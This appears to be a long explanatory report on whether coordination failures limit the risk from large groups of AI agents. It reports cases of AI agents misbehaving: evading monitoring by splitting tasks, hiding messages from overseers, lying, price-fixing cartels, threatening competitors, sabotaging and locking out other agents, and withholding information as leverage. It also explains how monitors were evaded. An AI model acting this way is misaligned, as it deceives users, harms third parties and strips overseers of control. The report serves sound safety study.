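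Agents without an orchestrator can still do well when their work requires little coordination. Anthropic gave 45 agents a forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source programs. The agents decided where to look, and a separate agent judged their findings. The group, running on Claude Mythos Preview, found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Agents that worked without contact, each in an assigned area, found 21 using 6.5 million. About half of the group's flaws were outside those assigned areas, and within them the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. Only 12 flaws were found by both methods, because the group's members had built their own tools and specialized in particular kinds of flaw. Assigning the work in advance gave no clear advantage, probably because an agent that misses a flaw doesn't hinder the others' searches.

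### Who the orchestrator would be

The coordination-limit argument depends heavily on whether the orchestrator is a person or an AI. A person who wants to misuse agents already has the goal and can supply the plan, so the agents don't need to conspire and only have to do their parts.

*Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) summarizes a real case, the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A hacking group used Claude to break its operation into subtasks that looked harmless, and other Claude agents carried them out. Anthropic's monitoring failed to detect the harmful tasks once the group had divided them this way.

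An orchestrator that divides up the work undermines the strongest support for the coordination-limit argument, which was that agents planning something forbidden would have to find willing partners and keep a secret. The workers in GTG-1002 didn't need to be willing, since each could mistake its task for legitimate work, and they couldn't give away a plan they didn't know. Anderson cites research by Makins and colleagues in which monitoring each agent separately failed when work was divided this way.

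GTG-1002 is weaker evidence about the scale of harm that orchestration makes possible. The attackers split the work partly to get around safeguards, and one capable agent without those safeguards might have done many of the same tasks. The case shows that a human can direct AI agents in a harmful project without the agents knowing its purpose, but not that the same method would work for a project as large as taking over a country.

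Propaganda may need large numbers of agents more than espionage does. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, a 2026 article in *Science*, Schroeder and colleagues warn about groups of AI-controlled accounts that keep the same identities over time and pursue a common objective while varying what they write. These accounts would aim to make a view look more popular than it is, which thousands of accounts might do convincingly but one can't.

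The work is also easy to divide. An operator can give each account its own personality, audience and message, and if one account argues badly, the others can continue. In that respect, the work is more like financial analysis than crafting in Minecraft. But the article is a warning about what such systems could do, and changing people's minds is harder than running thousands of believable accounts.

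The orchestrator could also be an AI. A single agent with a harmful goal could start other agents and give them tasks, so many AIs would not have to agree with each other. Developers are making the necessary tools widely available. Le Fil IA's *Claude d'Anthropic peut désormais orchestrer jusqu'à 1 000 agents IA en parallèle* (2026) describes an Anthropic product that lets a lead agent divide a task among up to 1,000 others. In the company's test, a single agent found at most 27 of 70 bugs hidden in a program, while the orchestrated group consistently found 66. The test had a harmless purpose, but searching a large program for flaws is also useful to an attacker.

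Developers also train agents to follow instructions from other agents, because an orchestrator is of little use if its workers don't cooperate. Anderson reports that OpenAI believes this training played an important part in the July 2026 incident by making agents inclined to defer to others. *NO CONSUMER SEEK IDEA* (Policy Tensor, 2026) describes how a hierarchy emerged among those agents without anyone assigning it.

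An AI acting without permission would need somewhere to run its workers, a problem that a company or a criminal group might not have. When Martin and colleagues put teams of 100 agents on one shared machine, they had to stop or restart more than half of the runs because memory, storage or processing power ran out. Their 1,000-agent team needed 1,000 separate virtual machines. A rogue agent inside a company with large computing resources might be able to use them, but an agent outside would have to pay for computers, steal access or persuade someone to provide it.

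### A single point that people can watch

An orchestrated group has a weakness in its lead, whose instructions reveal the overall purpose of the work. Stopping the lead may leave the workers with nothing to do, and watching it should be easier than inferring what a thousand agents are trying to do from their separate actions.

The Fermat experiment had several controls of this kind. The agents had no internet access, and their requests to the model, the database and the shared files passed through one gateway. A separate program checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a monitor reviewed the agents' actions afterwards.

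These controls depend on someone trustworthy running the system. In GTG-1002, the attackers directed the agents, and the company trying to stop them had to recognize a harmful plan from requests that looked innocent. The company would have had even less evidence if the attackers had run an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, on their own computers. Anderson notes that such models rely on refusing harmful requests, which leaves them very vulnerable to an attacker who divides the work.

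Stopping the lead agent may not end a project. Cursor's planners can create more planners, so there may be no single agent that holds the whole plan. If agents keep track of the project by storing the plan, the open tasks and the finished work in a shared database, a replacement could read these records and continue. People who wanted to shut the group down would also have to take away the database or the computers.

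### Proofs and code are easy to check

The proofs by Anthropic and Axiom come from a field that suits orchestration unusually well. Lean either accepts or rejects a proof, so the lead agent doesn't have to judge whether a worker's proof is correct. A failed proof also does no damage, so a worker can try as often as its budget allows.

The agents working on Fermat's Last Theorem also knew that a proof existed. Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who had been working on his own computer-checked version, notes that the agents' proof followed a 1995 account of the argument by Wiles and Richard Taylor. TNW's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* calls verification "the easier half" compared with discovering new mathematics. An orchestrator planning something nobody has done before would have to find the milestones as well as assign them.

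Even in programming, where good tests are often available, someone has to build them. *Parallel Claude Agents Build Linux-Compiling C Compiler* describes how agents wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. The tests had to be nearly perfect, because the agents would produce whatever passed them. Compiling Linux, a very large program, was also a single task that was hard to divide among agents. The solution was to compile a random selection of its files with the new compiler and the rest with GCC, an established one. Agents could then trace failures to particular files and fix different bugs at the same time. This way of dividing the work required a trusted compiler to compare against.

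Some harmful projects, like proofs, have clear tests of success. Attackers usually know whether they have got into a computer, and they can often try again. For those harms, the fact that proofs are easy to check offers little reassurance. In a campaign to seize political power, by contrast, the orchestrator would have to judge whether officials were really loyal or whether the public would resist, and its opponents would respond while it was still finding out. A mistake could also expose the plan. The evidence from mathematics gives no reason to think an orchestrator could check its workers' results in such a project, although it might still delegate the parts that do have clear tests, such as finding security flaws or moving money.

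### Naming a leader is not enough

Giving one agent the title of leader doesn't produce a working hierarchy. In its game project, Anthropic used a prompt to make one agent the CEO, but this made little difference. Yet the 1,000-agent Fermat team succeeded with similarly simple instructions, which told a lead to assign work and helpers to take it.

The two projects differed in several ways. The Fermat team had a newer model, a list of milestones, a database for claiming tasks and a program that could check whether a part was finished. The game team had to decide what would make a game enjoyable, and Anthropic concluded that its models have poor taste in such things and need a lot of human direction. A leader with the same poor taste as its workers can't correct their work. Giving the game team the Fermat team's model and tools, once with a leader and once without, would help separate the effect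 of hierarchy from that of having a goal a computer can check.

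## The reply that more capable models will coordinate better

The argument that coordination failures limit the danger is about current agents, and developers release new models every few months. The reply is that the failures in *CooperBench* and the AI Village are specific to particular generations of models, and that any limit they place on the danger will disappear as models improve.

Coordination could improve as models become more capable in general. An agent with a better memory loses track of a shared project less often, and an agent that is good at working out what others know and intend can avoid clashing with them. Developers improve these abilities for other reasons, so coordination would get better even if nobody aimed at it. Developers could also train for it directly by rewarding agents for working as a team.

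If general ability is enough for good coordination, tests of individual models should give some warning of how well groups will coordinate. If coordination takes special training, one developer's agents could become much better at it within a single generation while equally capable agents from another developer did not.

### Eighty agents and a fantasy game

In its twelve-hour game project, Anthropic also compared several generations of models. It ran groups of 10 to 80 agents on Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Sonnet 5, and asked each group to build a text-based open-world fantasy game playable in a web browser. It used three prompts: the one that appointed a CEO, one with only an instruction to form teams and work together, and one with a list of teams to form (such as core programming, artistic direction and play-testing). The choice of prompt made little difference,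 so the results below are averages over all three.

One of Anthropic's two measures of coordination was the fraction of pull requests (proposals to merge changes into the shared version of the program) that agents had merged by the end. If two proposals conflict, someone has to reconcile them, or the work goes to waste.

The other measure was code sharing. For each file an agent worked on, Anthropic calculated how much of it other agents had written, then averaged these figures, weighting each file by how much of it the agent had written itself. If an agent wrote 90% of one file and 20% of another, and other agents wrote the rest, its score is (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.8) / (0.9 + 0.2), or about 0.23. An agent scores zero if no other agent worked on any of its files.

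Both numbers are necessary, because a group can merge everything simply by having its members stay out of each other's files.

Groups running on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 did worst. Their agents worked on the same files, but often made conflicting changes and then abandoned them. With 80 agents, the Sonnet group opened 876 pull requests and the Opus group opened 980, and both closed few of them. The fraction of pull requests merged also fell steeply as these groups grew.

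Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their pull requests, but their agents hardly worked together. The typical agent wrote nearly all of the code in its own files, which left little room for conflicts. This is a sensible way to organize some projects, and human programmers do it too. It works less well when the parts depend on each other, as combat, characters and inventory do in a game, because an agent that stays in its own files can't repair a fault in how two files interact.

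Of the five models, only Sonnet 5 had both a high merge rate and a relatively high level of code sharing, though all five shared little code. Sonnet 5 was the newest, but it comes from a cheaper and generally less capable line than Opus and Mythos, so its lead suggests that something besides general ability helped. That may have been a change in training, but Anthropic doesn't identify a cause.

Every game was bad. They didn't run at a speed that suited human players, their interfaces were baffling, and they were very hard to learn. Sonnet 5's smoother teamwork didn't produce a better result, so the experiment shows progress in how agents coordinate but not in what a group can achieve. The quality of the games is also a poor measure of coordination, since Anthropic blames it partly on the models' taste, which a group of agents trying to break into computers wouldn't need.

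### Facts that only one member knows

The best evidence that general ability improves coordination comes from Anthropic's committee puzzle, which psychologists call a hidden profile. A small example shows why the puzzle is hard.

Suppose four agents are choosing between two job candidates, Ada and Ben. All four know three points in Ada's favour and one in Ben's. Each agent also knows one point in Ben's favour that nobody else knows. If every point counts equally, each agent starts with three points for Ada and two for Ben, so all four prefer Ada. But together they know five points for Ben and only three for Ada, so Ben is the better choice.

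Discussing the points that all four agents know doesn't change their preferences. If one agent mentions its private point, the other three count three points on each side, while the speaker still prefers Ada. All four will favour Ben only once at least three of them have shared their private points and the others have taken those points into account. Each agent therefore has to recognize that its own information matters even though everyone seems to agree.

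Anthropic ran 400 of these discussions for each model, on subjects such as hiring, investment and buying property. Mythos 5 groups were right about 85% of the time. Groups on the other models did worse than the 50% expected from chance, because the facts their members shared favored the wrong answer.

A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right, so the models could weigh the evidence, and the groups failed because their members didn't share it or didn't use it. Anthropic reports that performance rose with the models' intelligence, but the rise wasn't smooth. None of the other models scored above 36%, so their scores alone gave little reason to expect such a jump from the next one.

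Mythos 5 also did well on a test that requires nearly the opposite skill. A single agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate. Nobody warned the agent, but the scouts' reports overlapped, so it could notice when one scout kept contradicting the others. Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time even when the scout lied more often, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

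An agent has to take a lone dissenter seriously in the hidden-profile test and stop believing a lone liar in the scout test. A model that had only become more trusting would have done better on the first test and worse on the second. Mythos 5's results suggest that it is better at judging whom to believe, which is useful to any group without a manager, including agents that are conspiring.

These tests were short, however. If a long project depended on ten such decisions, and the group had an 85% chance of getting each one right and couldn't correct mistakes later, its chance of getting all ten right would be 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%.

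### Withholding help that costs nothing

Greater ability doesn't benefit a group if its members don't use it to help one another. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) studied this in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* by making cooperation as easy as they could.

In their game, ten agents running on the same model play for twenty rounds. Each starts with a different part of 100 pieces of information. Each agent always has two tasks, and each task requires four particular pieces. A public directory lists who holds what. On its turn, an agent can request pieces, send pieces and submit finished tasks, all without limit or penalty. An agent keeps a copy of whatever it sends.

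An agent earns $10,000 for each task it submits and neither gains nor loses anything by helping others. The researchers told all the agents to cooperate and maximize the group's total revenue. The best strategy is simple. An agent asks for everything it needs, sends everything others ask for, and submits each task as soon as it is complete. A program that followed this strategy finished about 204 tasks.

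To find out why models fell short, the researchers also automated each half of the exchange. In one version, software made all the requests, so the agents mainly had to answer them. In the other, software answered all the requests, so the agents only had to ask for the right pieces and submit their tasks. The table gives each model's output as a percentage of the program's.

| Model | Normal game | Requests automated | Answers automated |
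|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8% | 70.5% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% |

OpenAI's o3 did much worse than the smaller o3-mini. It could clearly play the game, because it reached 95% when software supplied the answers. But it often treated information as something to bargain with. About 39% of its recorded thoughts explicitly mentioned withholding or leverage, including one that referred to a piece of information as "a great bargaining chip". Yadav and colleagues found no such reasoning in Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.

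The results for o3-mini are harder to interpret. Yadav and colleagues attribute its low score with automated requests to withholding or delay. Yet in the normal game it sent about 95 truthful answers for every 100 requests, which a model that was simply unwilling to share wouldn't do. Perhaps the automatic system sent more requests than o3-mini could handle well, in which case the scores with automated requests measure more than willingness to help.

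The paper's title also claims more than its statistics support. Across the eight models, the correlation between general capability and performance in the game was close to zero (0.16), but with so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The study measured capability by a ranking based on people's votes for chatbot answers, which isn't a very good guide to how a model acts as an agent. All eight models date from 2025. So the study shows that a capable model can cooperate badly, but not that capable models generally cooperate less.

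Small changes had large effects. When the researchers paid the sender $1,000 for each piece it shared, o3's output nearly tripled. When they spelled out the best strategy, GPT-5-mini's output doubled. A modest incentive or a clearer instruction might therefore remove a coordination limit, even if greater intelligence alone does not.

### The Village's second fundraiser

Stronger models also did worse in the AI Village. In 2025, its agents spent about two hours a day for 30 days raising money for charity. They collected $1,481 for Helen Keller International and $503 for the Malaria Consortium, according to Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap*. Tekofsky (2026) reports in *More capable AI, less money raised* that the agents raised $510 when the project repeated the exercise in 2026 with newer models and a similar number of hours.

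Tekofsky mainly blames a loss of human interest. In 2025, people watching the agents were the main source of donations and could join the group chat to help. By 2026, only agents could use the chat, and an AI fundraiser was no longer much of a novelty. Tekofsky rejects the conclusion that the older models were better at fundraising. The amounts raised are therefore weak evidence that coordination either improved or worsened.

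How the agents spent their time is more informative. They produced several websites, a promotional video and a quiz, which Tekofsky considers more impressive than the previous year's work. But they aimed most of their promotion at other AIs. They had just spent a week on social networks for agents and carried on there. On one small blogging platform, Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments. A well-coordinated group would presumably have noticed that it was asking for donations from AIs, which had no money.

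Memory also remained a problem. Gemini 3.1 made a note to avoid some online threads where agents were talking in circles. When it later condensed its memory file, this sensible note became a warning about "context collapse within the simulation". GPT-5.4 didn't keep putting itself to sleep, as GPT-4o had in 2025, or get stuck in loops, as GPT-4.1 had, but it spent its time repeatedly searching the Village's history to see what was going on.

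### Does intelligence bring coordination?

Anthropic concluded from its experiments that "Coordination doesn't naturally emerge from stronger intelligence", nor from making each model well aligned on its own. Its hidden-profile results did improve with intelligence, but both findings can hold if intelligence supplies only some of what a group needs. A smarter agent can judge a colleague's evidence better, but it may still not ask what its colleague is doing.

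Anthropic suspects that to coordinate themselves, agents must consistently consider what others think and how they will react, and must know when to stop pursuing their own instructions and defer or negotiate. Capability alone isn't enough for an agent to know when to stop, because developers also want agents that keep going without supervision. In the programming feud, newer models agreed to more truces, but the Mythos models often locked the others out first.

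All of these tests predate the models released since September 2026, and there don't appear to be comparable results for those models yet. The 1,000 agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem ran on one of the newer models, Claude Fable 5.2, but they had a lead and a shared database, so their success doesn't show how well they would have organized themselves without them.

### Training agents to work in teams

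Developers can train agents to coordinate rather than wait for coordination to emerge from intelligence. They train agents largely by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the tasks involve several agents, the model can learn teamwork the same way it learns to program.

The team training that developers have publicly described uses subagents, which are agents that another agent starts and directs. According to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI trains its leading models to launch a small number of subagents, delegate work to them and exchange information through an official collaboration tool. A model trained this way learns to give orders to other agents, and it may also learn to take them, since a subagent's task comes from another agent rather than a person.

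Developers have a strong commercial reason to extend this training. Customers want to hand over larger jobs, and a team of agents can finish some of them faster than a single agent. In February 2026, Anthropic's coding product began to support teams in which a lead agent delegates to others working in parallel (Osmani, *Claude Code Swarms*, 2026). Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* promotes a further step, in which agents join a workspace shared by a team of people. Anderson expects developers to use more of this training, and more complex forms of it, as they prepare agents for bigger tasks.

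### Communication that nobody asked for

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI searched its training records and found that some agents had learned to communicate without the official tool. Typically, one agent left a note in shared storage, either as a reminder to itself or to test the system. Another agent found the note, inferred that other agents were present, and started using the same place for messages. OpenAI gives a hypothetical example in which an agent hides a message in a web address that answers one test question and asks for the answer to another.

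OpenAI believes that this behaviour began when agents learned, from training with the collaboration tool, that working with others helped, and then did it where they were supposed to work alone. Training then reinforced the behaviour. In one training run that contributed to the model behind most of the attack, the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed fairly constant, but the rate of more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they shouldn't have, rose sharply.

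Anderson reports that OpenAI partly blames subagent training for the agents' deference, which goes further than the company's own account. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the unauthorized communication to multi-agent training and lists the agents' readiness to adopt each other's goals as a separate problem. The same training could easily have caused both, because a good subagent does what another agent tells it to. But OpenAI's published evidence is mainly about communication.

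A comparison between two models also suggests that training mattered more than size. The internal model that drove the attack was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had trained it to advance "persistence and multiagent collaboration", according to a passage that CyberScoop quotes from the company's report. Redwood Research estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity. The comparison would be strong evidence if the two models had run in equal numbers and with equal budgets, but the published accounts don't establish that they did.

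### Rewards for the whole group

Some agents in the attack did more than follow orders. Wijk and colleagues found that they risked failing their own tasks to collect information for others, and that hardly any agents tried to free-ride. This behavior is puzzling if training rewards each agent only for its own score.

The forum post *Reward sacrifice in the Hugging Face incident may generalize* suggests that OpenAI had trained agents in groups and given every member the group's total reward. Suppose that five agents each have a 10% chance of solving a problem alone. If one gives up its own attempt to explore for the others, and this raises their chances to 20% each, the expected number of solutions rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The explorer's expected reward falls by 0.1 if agents receive only their own rewards, but rises by 0.3 if each receives the group's total, so training on the group's total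 will favour the sacrifice.

OpenAI has used shared rewards before, when it trained agents to play the team video game Dota 2. A setting called "team spirit" determined how much each agent's reward depended on the team's average. But the company hasn't confirmed that it trained the model behind the attack this way, so this is still a guess.

A commenter on the post proposed a simpler explanation, that agents trained as subagents learn to follow instructions they find in their surroundings, even when doing so lowers their own score. Such agents should make sacrifices when told to, whereas agents trained on shared rewards should make them when they calculate that the group will benefit. The commenter found examples of both kinds of sacrifice in the report by Wijk and colleagues.

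Unauthorized coordination has also occurred outside OpenAI. Anderson describes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other test runs. Anderson would find these cases less worrying if subagent training explains them too than if the agents discovered on their own that secret cooperation helps them get high scores.

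### What else agents learn from team training

The side effects of team training depend on what developers reward. When agents succeed or fail together, they may learn to defer too readily. Anderson warns that if they also have to keep their messages short, they may develop ways of communicating that people find hard to read. Rewarding each agent for its own contribution gives it an incentive to exaggerate that contribution and hide useful work so that others can't take credit for it.

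Agents can behave worse when they compete. In *Vending Bench Arena*, a test where agents run rival simulated businesses, Claude lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened competitors and refused to pay refunds. Anderson reports that Anthropic attributed this to training on business tasks and training meant to help Claude resist hostile agents. The company left that training out of Opus 4.8, and the behaviour disappeared.

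Developers can use direct training to change how agents treat one another from one model to the next. This is a stronger reason to expect better coordination than gains in general ability, because it doesn't require a breakthrough in intelligence. Developers could also train models to make some kinds of coordination less likely. OpenAI is building training tasks that teach its models to distrust unauthorized instructions, including those from other agents.

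If this works, agents would cooperate when their operator wants them to and refuse instructions from strangers on a message board. That would make an unplanned collective like the one in July less likely. It would do little against a criminal who operates the agents, because the criminal's instructions would count as authorized, and training the agents to work together well would then help the criminal.

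## The reply that groups do harm without coordinating

Better teamwork makes agents more dangerous only where the harm requires them to work together. A group can also produce an outcome that none of its members chose. In a bank run, each depositor withdraws money to be safe, and the bank fails although nobody wanted it to.

The coordination-limit argument starts from harms that require many agents to act jointly (premise 1). According to this reply, those harms may be out of reach for now, but a large group of agents can be dangerous in other ways. If agents cause harm by each acting separately, their inability to plan together doesn't prevent it. That inability can even make things worse, because agents that coordinated well might notice the problem and stop.

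### Many copies making the same choice

People in the same situation usually make different choices, but copies of one model often make the same one. In Anthropic's game project, 18 of the 30 agents chose the same name for a branch. In several runs, agents with no guidance on what to write about gave their first short story the same title, "The Cartographer's Last Commission". In another trial, each agent had to build something impressive, and over half built either a compiler or a ray tracer (a program that draws images by simulating light). Although the agents could talk to each other, those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

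Agents that behave alike do more damage when they share a resource. The uncoordinated agents in Anthropic's job-queue experiment set up programs that asked for a slot 30 times a second, and in one run the system accepted only about one request in 20,500. Asking more often makes sense for any one agent, but when all of them do it, hardly any work gets through. The lack of coordination causes the harm here, and Anthropic suggests that a forum for agreeing on rules might prevent it if the agents are inclined to collaborate.

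Correlation changes how harmful acts are distributed, but not their average number. Suppose each of 1,000 agents has a 1% chance of doing something harmful on a given day. The table compares agents that behave independently with agents that always do the same thing.

| | Independent | Fully correlated |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of harmful acts | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of none | about 1 in 23,000 | 99% |
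| Chance of 50 or more | less than 1 in a billion billion | 1% |
| Chance of all 1,000 | 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰ | 1% |

If a security team can handle up to 50 incidents a day, independent agents will almost never overwhelm it, but fully correlated agents will overwhelm it about once every hundred days. On the other days, the correlated agents will cause no incidents.

Real agents fall in between, but even a weak correlation can make the total number of acts vary much more. For *n* agents that each act with probability *p*, and a correlation of *ρ* between any two of them, the variance of the total is *np*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*). In the example, the standard deviation is about 3 acts if *ρ* is zero and about 32 if *ρ* is 0.1.

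Correlation also makes rare failures harder to find. If each agent has a 1% chance of failing, a developer who tests 100 independent agents has a 63% chance of seeing at least one failure. If whatever triggers the failure affects all copies alike, testing 100 copies in the same situation gives only a 1% chance, the same as testing one. The developer would have to vary the situation instead of adding copies. But a fix that works for one copy should work for the rest.

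One could object that the laboratory exaggerates the problem, because Anthropic's 30 agents had the same model and the same task and started at the same moment. Anthropic expects agents outside the laboratory to vary more, since they will have different histories and won't all run on Claude. But it still expects agents in the same situation to act much more alike than people would. A company that runs a thousand copies of an agent with the same prompt in one code repository is fairly close to the laboratory conditions.

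Using different models doesn't always help either. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) had seven very small language models compete for a resource that only some of them could use at once, like electric cars sharing a few charging points. Mixed groups that learned from experience hardly ever overloaded the resource when it had room for more than about half of the agents, but when it had less room, they overloaded it more often than a baseline group of identical agents did.

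Johnson goes too far in concluding that a city with seven cars and two charging points should give all the cars the same cheap software. The agents in the baseline group decided by independent coin flips, with the odds set to match the capacity. Real copies of a model would lack information about the capacity and would not choose independently. The group that did worst under scarcity also consisted of identical agents, which learned from their results and tended to make the same choices. The experiment therefore gives little reason to prefer copies, even though diversity doesn't always prevent overload.

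### High prices without an agreement

Companies that compete on price would all earn more if prices stayed high, but each can win customers by slightly undercutting the others. Suppose two sellers pay $10 for a product, and 100 customers buy from whichever is cheaper. If both charge $14, they split the customers and earn $200 each per round. A seller that cuts its price to $13.90 gets every customer and earns $390. But if its rival then drops to $10, neither earns anything from then on. A seller that expects this response does better over three rounds by staying at $14, which earns it $600. When sellers keep prices high for this kind of reason, without any agreement, economists call it tacit collusion.

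The agents in Anthropic's simulated market went further and made an explicit agreement when they had a private channel. One pointed out in the first round that a price war "just burns everyone's margin". *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, a forum post, describes similar behaviour in a simulated auction, where models from every major developer used an optional chat channel to form cartels without being told to.

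Anthropic also counts price matching without a private channel as collusion, but matching prices don't prove it. Sellers in a highly competitive market also end up charging the same price, and Anthropic doesn't report how far above the wholesale price these agents' prices settled.

Earlier studies give better evidence because they compare prices with the competitive level. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, used programs that were much simpler than language models and learned by trial and error which prices were profitable. The programs learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. If one undercut the others, the others punished it with low prices for a while and then gradually returned to high ones. Such programs were unlikely to be a threat in practice, because they needed long and costly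 training and competitors could easily exploit them.

Language models don't need that training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds. Each saw both prices and its own sales and profit, and was told to maximize long-run profit. Neither was told that its rival was an AI. Prices settled above the competitive level under two sets of instructions. When the instructions put extra stress on profit, the pair earned nearly as much as a monopolist would. Prices were lower when the instructions mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually sells more.

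The agents wrote notes for themselves after each round, and many of these expressed worry about price wars. To test whether the worry affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulation and replaced an agent's notes with ones that recommended avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices, so fear of retaliation was at least part of the cause, as in the two-seller example above. Prices were also high when the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2.

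There were only two of these agents, though, and they were nearly identical. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied both the number of agents and their similarity in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, mostly using the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1. The table shows how far above the competitive level prices ended up.

| Sellers | Price increase |
|---|---|
| Two similar agents | 22% |
| Two agents, one focused on short-term profit | 10% |
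| Two agents, one with less data on past prices | 7% |
| Two agents running on models of different sizes | 21% |
| Three similar agents | 36% |
| Four similar agents | 11% |
| Five similar agents | 3% |

Differences in goals or information weakened collusion, but a difference in ability did not, because the larger model led and the smaller one followed. Lasting collusion never appeared with five sellers. In a separate test, agents running on GPT-5-mini responded to an explicit instruction to avoid collusion, so a company that wants to compete can give its agents that instruction.

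The way a company sets up its agents also affects prices. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied sellers of identical goods, a market in which most ordinary pricing algorithms charge close to cost. Language-model agents that read the full history of their rivals' prices and chose a new price every round kept prices high. Agents that read only a summary and updated their strategy every 25 rounds moved towards the competitive price when they faced each other. In some mixed markets, one agent held a high price while the other repeatedly undercut it, and both stayed above cost. An auditor who examined only the model and its prompt could miss these effects.

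Sharing a model may itself encourage collusion. *LLM Collusion*, a theoretical analysis by Cao and Hu, considers two sellers that take pricing advice from the same model, which leans somewhat towards high prices. If the model's answers vary enough, the sellers end up competing in the long run. Making the answers more consistent, which companies generally want for reliability, can lead the sellers to collude instead.

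Evidence from real markets comes from older pricing software. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, found that where two or three German petrol stations competed, margins rose only if all of them adopted the software. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) notes that most research on algorithmic collusion covers markets with two sellers, although both theory and experiments with people suggest that collusion gets harder as sellers are added. Tacit collusion is thus a good example of harm without a joint plan, but not of harm that grows with the number of agents, and the coordination-limit argument is mainly about large groups.

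### Biases that appear only in a group

A group can also develop a preference that its members didn't have at the start. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) randomly paired agents from groups of 24 and had each name a letter. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The agents remembered their last five rounds but didn't know they belonged to a group.

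Every group settled on a single letter, and for three of the four models this took about 15 rounds. Groups of 200 also settled on one. These groups organized themselves successfully, unlike the groups of sixteen in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, but they had a much easier task. An agent only had to repeat a letter that had worked, or copy its partner's letter when its own had not.

In one version, the only letters were Q and M. Agents running on Llama 3.1 had no significant preference in their first round, choosing M 50.8% of the time. The groups still came to favour M because the agents reacted unevenly to early failures. After playing M against a partner's Q and then Q against another partner's M, an agent chose M about 85% of the time. After the same two failures in the reverse order, it chose Q only 45% of the time. By the third round, 56% of agents chose M, and the lead grew as agents repeated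 what had worked.

The agents were unbiased only in a narrow sense, because a developer would have found no bias when testing one agent with an empty memory but would have found it with the right two memories. The choice of a letter also harms nobody, and Flint Ashery and colleagues leave conventions about matters such as race and gender to future work. But the experiment shows how a small bias can become a group-wide rule when each agent learns from the others.

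Discussion can have a similar effect on factual mistakes. According to *One axis no brake*, debate among agents that mostly start with a wrong answer tends to produce a confident, wrong consensus. In its multiple-choice tests, adding agents, different models or a stronger member didn't fix this, but giving the agents new information before they revised their answers helped. Such information might also have helped the AI Village agents that searched for a nonexistent contact list.

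### Agents with incompatible instructions

The programming feud was based on something Anthropic had seen in real use. Three agents had instructions to rewrite one program in different languages. Each model had 120 runs of up to four hours each.

Sabotage occurred with every model, but Anthropic distinguishes three ways the runs ended: by force, when one agent locked the others out; by passivity, when all but one gave up; and by a truce that all the agents accepted.

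Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled within two hours, while dozens of runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 were still unresolved when time ran out. Mythos 5 did best, reaching a truce in 98% of runs, though some of these truces came only after one agent had won by force and then reversed its win.

Here too, poor coordination was a source of danger. The agents had no reason to fight once they understood that their instructions conflicted, and in many of the truces they apologized, cleaned up and asked a human to decide. The models that were worst at considering one another's goals did the most damage.

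But a truce doesn't always serve the users who gave the instructions. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which language gave the fastest program. The agent working in Rust looked for a measure that would seem neutral but favour Rust. It won, and the other two agents abandoned their users' instructions. Those users might have had good reasons for wanting a slower language.

The experiment probably overstates how much damage such conflicts would do in a well-run company. The agents had enough control over the shared machine to lock each other out, which ordinary access rules would have prevented. Telling them about each other at the start might also have avoided the fight.

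### Bad ideas that spread

Anderson warns of "sudden turns", in which a large group of agents becomes misaligned (starts pursuing something its operators don't want) in one particular situation. In many older accounts of AI risk, an agent secretly has the same harmful goal in every situation and waits for a good moment to act on it. A sudden turn doesn't require such a goal, so evidence that today's models aren't secretly plotting wouldn't rule one out.

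A bad idea could pass from one agent to another in messages, or reach many agents at once through something they all read, such as a popular website or a company's shared code. In the second case the agents don't need to communicate, and a single trigger could produce the fully correlated outcome in the earlier table. Anderson therefore recommends that AI monitors run on different models from the agents they monitor, ideally from different model families, so that the same trigger is less likely to affect both.

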